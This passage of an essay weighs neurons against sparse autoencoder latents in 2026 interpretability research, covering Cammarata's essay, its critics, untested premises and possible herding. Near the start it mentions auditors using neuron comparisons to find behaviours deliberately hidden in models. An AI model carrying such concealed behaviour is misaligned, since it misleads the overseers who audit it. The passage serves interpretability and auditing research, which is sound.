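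Neurons thus have the same weakness as SAE latents when labels are available. But they are already part of the model, so using them doesn't require training an SAE. They also exist both before and after further training, so researchers can compare the two versions of a model neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap used this comparison to help an auditor find behaviours that others had hidden in models. In *AuditBench*, by contrast, the SAEs came from the original model and could easily have missed something new. The two studies used different tests, so they don't show which method works better for auditing.

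### Objections to the essay

One researcher called Cammarata's essay a major moment in scientific history, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the MIT Technology Review article. Christopher Potts, who had criticised the rush to SAEs in 2024, thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. He was not objecting to research on neurons in general, since he had commented on a draft of the paper by Arora and colleagues.

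Potts's word "hunch" fairly describes the language-model estimate as it stood in October, when Cammarata had published a preliminary audit but not the technical results. It is too harsh for the retrained image models, and Goodfire's November study addressed part of Potts's complaint.

Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center put the share of the best models' internal workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and thought the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because a person can know what each part of a model represents without being able to explain the model's behavior. The circuit for a simple question about Texas had 257 neurons, counting only those with large effects.

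Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture. Cammarata replied to his critics that some people had taken his claims too far, and that nobody yet knew how much combinations of neurons matter.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different problem after Goodfire's second publication. Safety researchers care most about what models do in situations nobody expected, so the choice of text for testing neurons is crucial. A 2.9% rise in average loss could hide a large change in behaviour that appears once in a million prompts. This applies equally to SAEs, which also learn from samples of text.

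### Had anyone tested the premise?

The case for SAEs combined the claims that neurons are hard to interpret and that superposition is the reason. Researchers had tested the first claim by 2023. The median neuron scored 0 in Jermyn's blind ratings, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Given these results, it was reasonable to look for something better than neurons.

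The larger failure was that few people checked neurons again as models and tools improved. Many later comparisons didn't include real neurons. Cunningham's and OpenAI's teams compared latents with individual dimensions of the residual stream, a much weaker baseline. Arora and colleagues point out that even Anthropic's 2025 work on attribution graphs left out the simplest comparison, which was to use the same tracing method with neurons in place of transcoders.

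Earlier results had hinted at problems. In 2022 Anthropic tried a different activation function, which determines how strongly a neuron responds, and more neurons became readable, suggesting that readability depends partly on a model's design. But *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* recounts that the researchers suspected superposition had merely moved into the smaller activations, so the result did little to weaken the hypothesis. Bricken's team also found that neurons could be polysemantic without superposition, and neurons beat SAE latents in Chaudhary and Geiger's 2024 comparison.

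A useful first test would have taken little time. *Do we need sparsity afterall* describes a project of about 20 hours on Gemma-2-2B, which its author did for an application to study under Nanda. The author could often interpret the neurons with the largest effects without an SAE. Someone could have run a similar test soon after Google released Gemma 2 in 2024. It probably wouldn't have shown that neurons match SAEs, because Arora and colleagues needed a newer attribution method to show that. But it might have shown that neurons should be a standard baseline.

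The premise may also have been more accurate in 2023 than it is now. Arora's team suggests that newer model designs, including neurons that multiply two sums and mixture-of-experts layers, may have made neuron activity sparser. If so, researchers' doubts about neurons were justified for the models they had then, but they should not have assumed the same doubts would apply to later models.

Even if neurons are readable, superposition may still occur elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons share a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Many SAEs, including Anthropic's for Claude 3 Sonnet, work on the residual stream, so they may still address a real problem.

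### Whether the interest in neurons is herding

The research on neurons looks sounder than the publicity about it when judged by the tests used for the earlier episodes. The table shows what each group compared neurons with.

| Date in 2026 | Work | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Arora and colleagues | SAEs and the MLP's output |
| Mid-October | Cammarata | Image models with different sizes and architectures |
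| 10 November | Tigges and colleagues | Random text and random directions |
| 23 November | Shone and Dunlap | Text searches, trained classifiers and trained steering methods |
| 28 November | inneratom-ai | The same sparsity measure across 23 models |

Arora's team published the comparison with SAEs more than eight months before Cammarata's essay, so it wasn't following the excitement. The two Anthropic studies came out less than six weeks after the essay. Studies of that size can be done in that time, but the work probably began before the essay appeared. The groups are only partly independent. Shone and Dunlap studied the same model as Arora's team, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used the same set of automatic neuron descriptions. The two Goodfire publications also share an author.

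A prominent researcher's essay with a bold title set off the excitement, although a more direct comparison with SAEs had been public since January. This is what one would expect if researchers were deferring to prestige, even if the essay also contained new evidence.

Money was also at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. A newcomer could reasonably conclude that studying neurons would help their career, regardless of the evidence for the approach.

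Goodfire had also changed its emphasis before. It launched with an SAE in 2024, but by March 2026 its researchers were explaining a shift from SAEs to the geometry of activations in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* called the evidence for curved structures, such as a circle of months, "abundant and undeniable". Such structures are compatible with readable neurons, since many of them could together form a circle. Some of the people involved had good reasons to stay with SAEs. Curt Tigges had helped to write SAELens, and Tom McGrath had led the defence of SAEs as tools for discovery. Their willingness to study something else looks like learning from evidence, though a start-up also benefits from having a new idea to offer.

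The clearest contrast with the earlier rush to SAEs is how soon researchers tested neurons against baselines. AxBench, which compared SAEs with simpler methods, appeared almost 16 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Researchers compared neurons with SAEs before the publicity, and with trained classifiers within six weeks of the essay. Within three weeks of the publication of Goodfire's sparsity result, inneratom-ai tested it on other models. The group was still preparing its test of the 90% estimate at the end of November.
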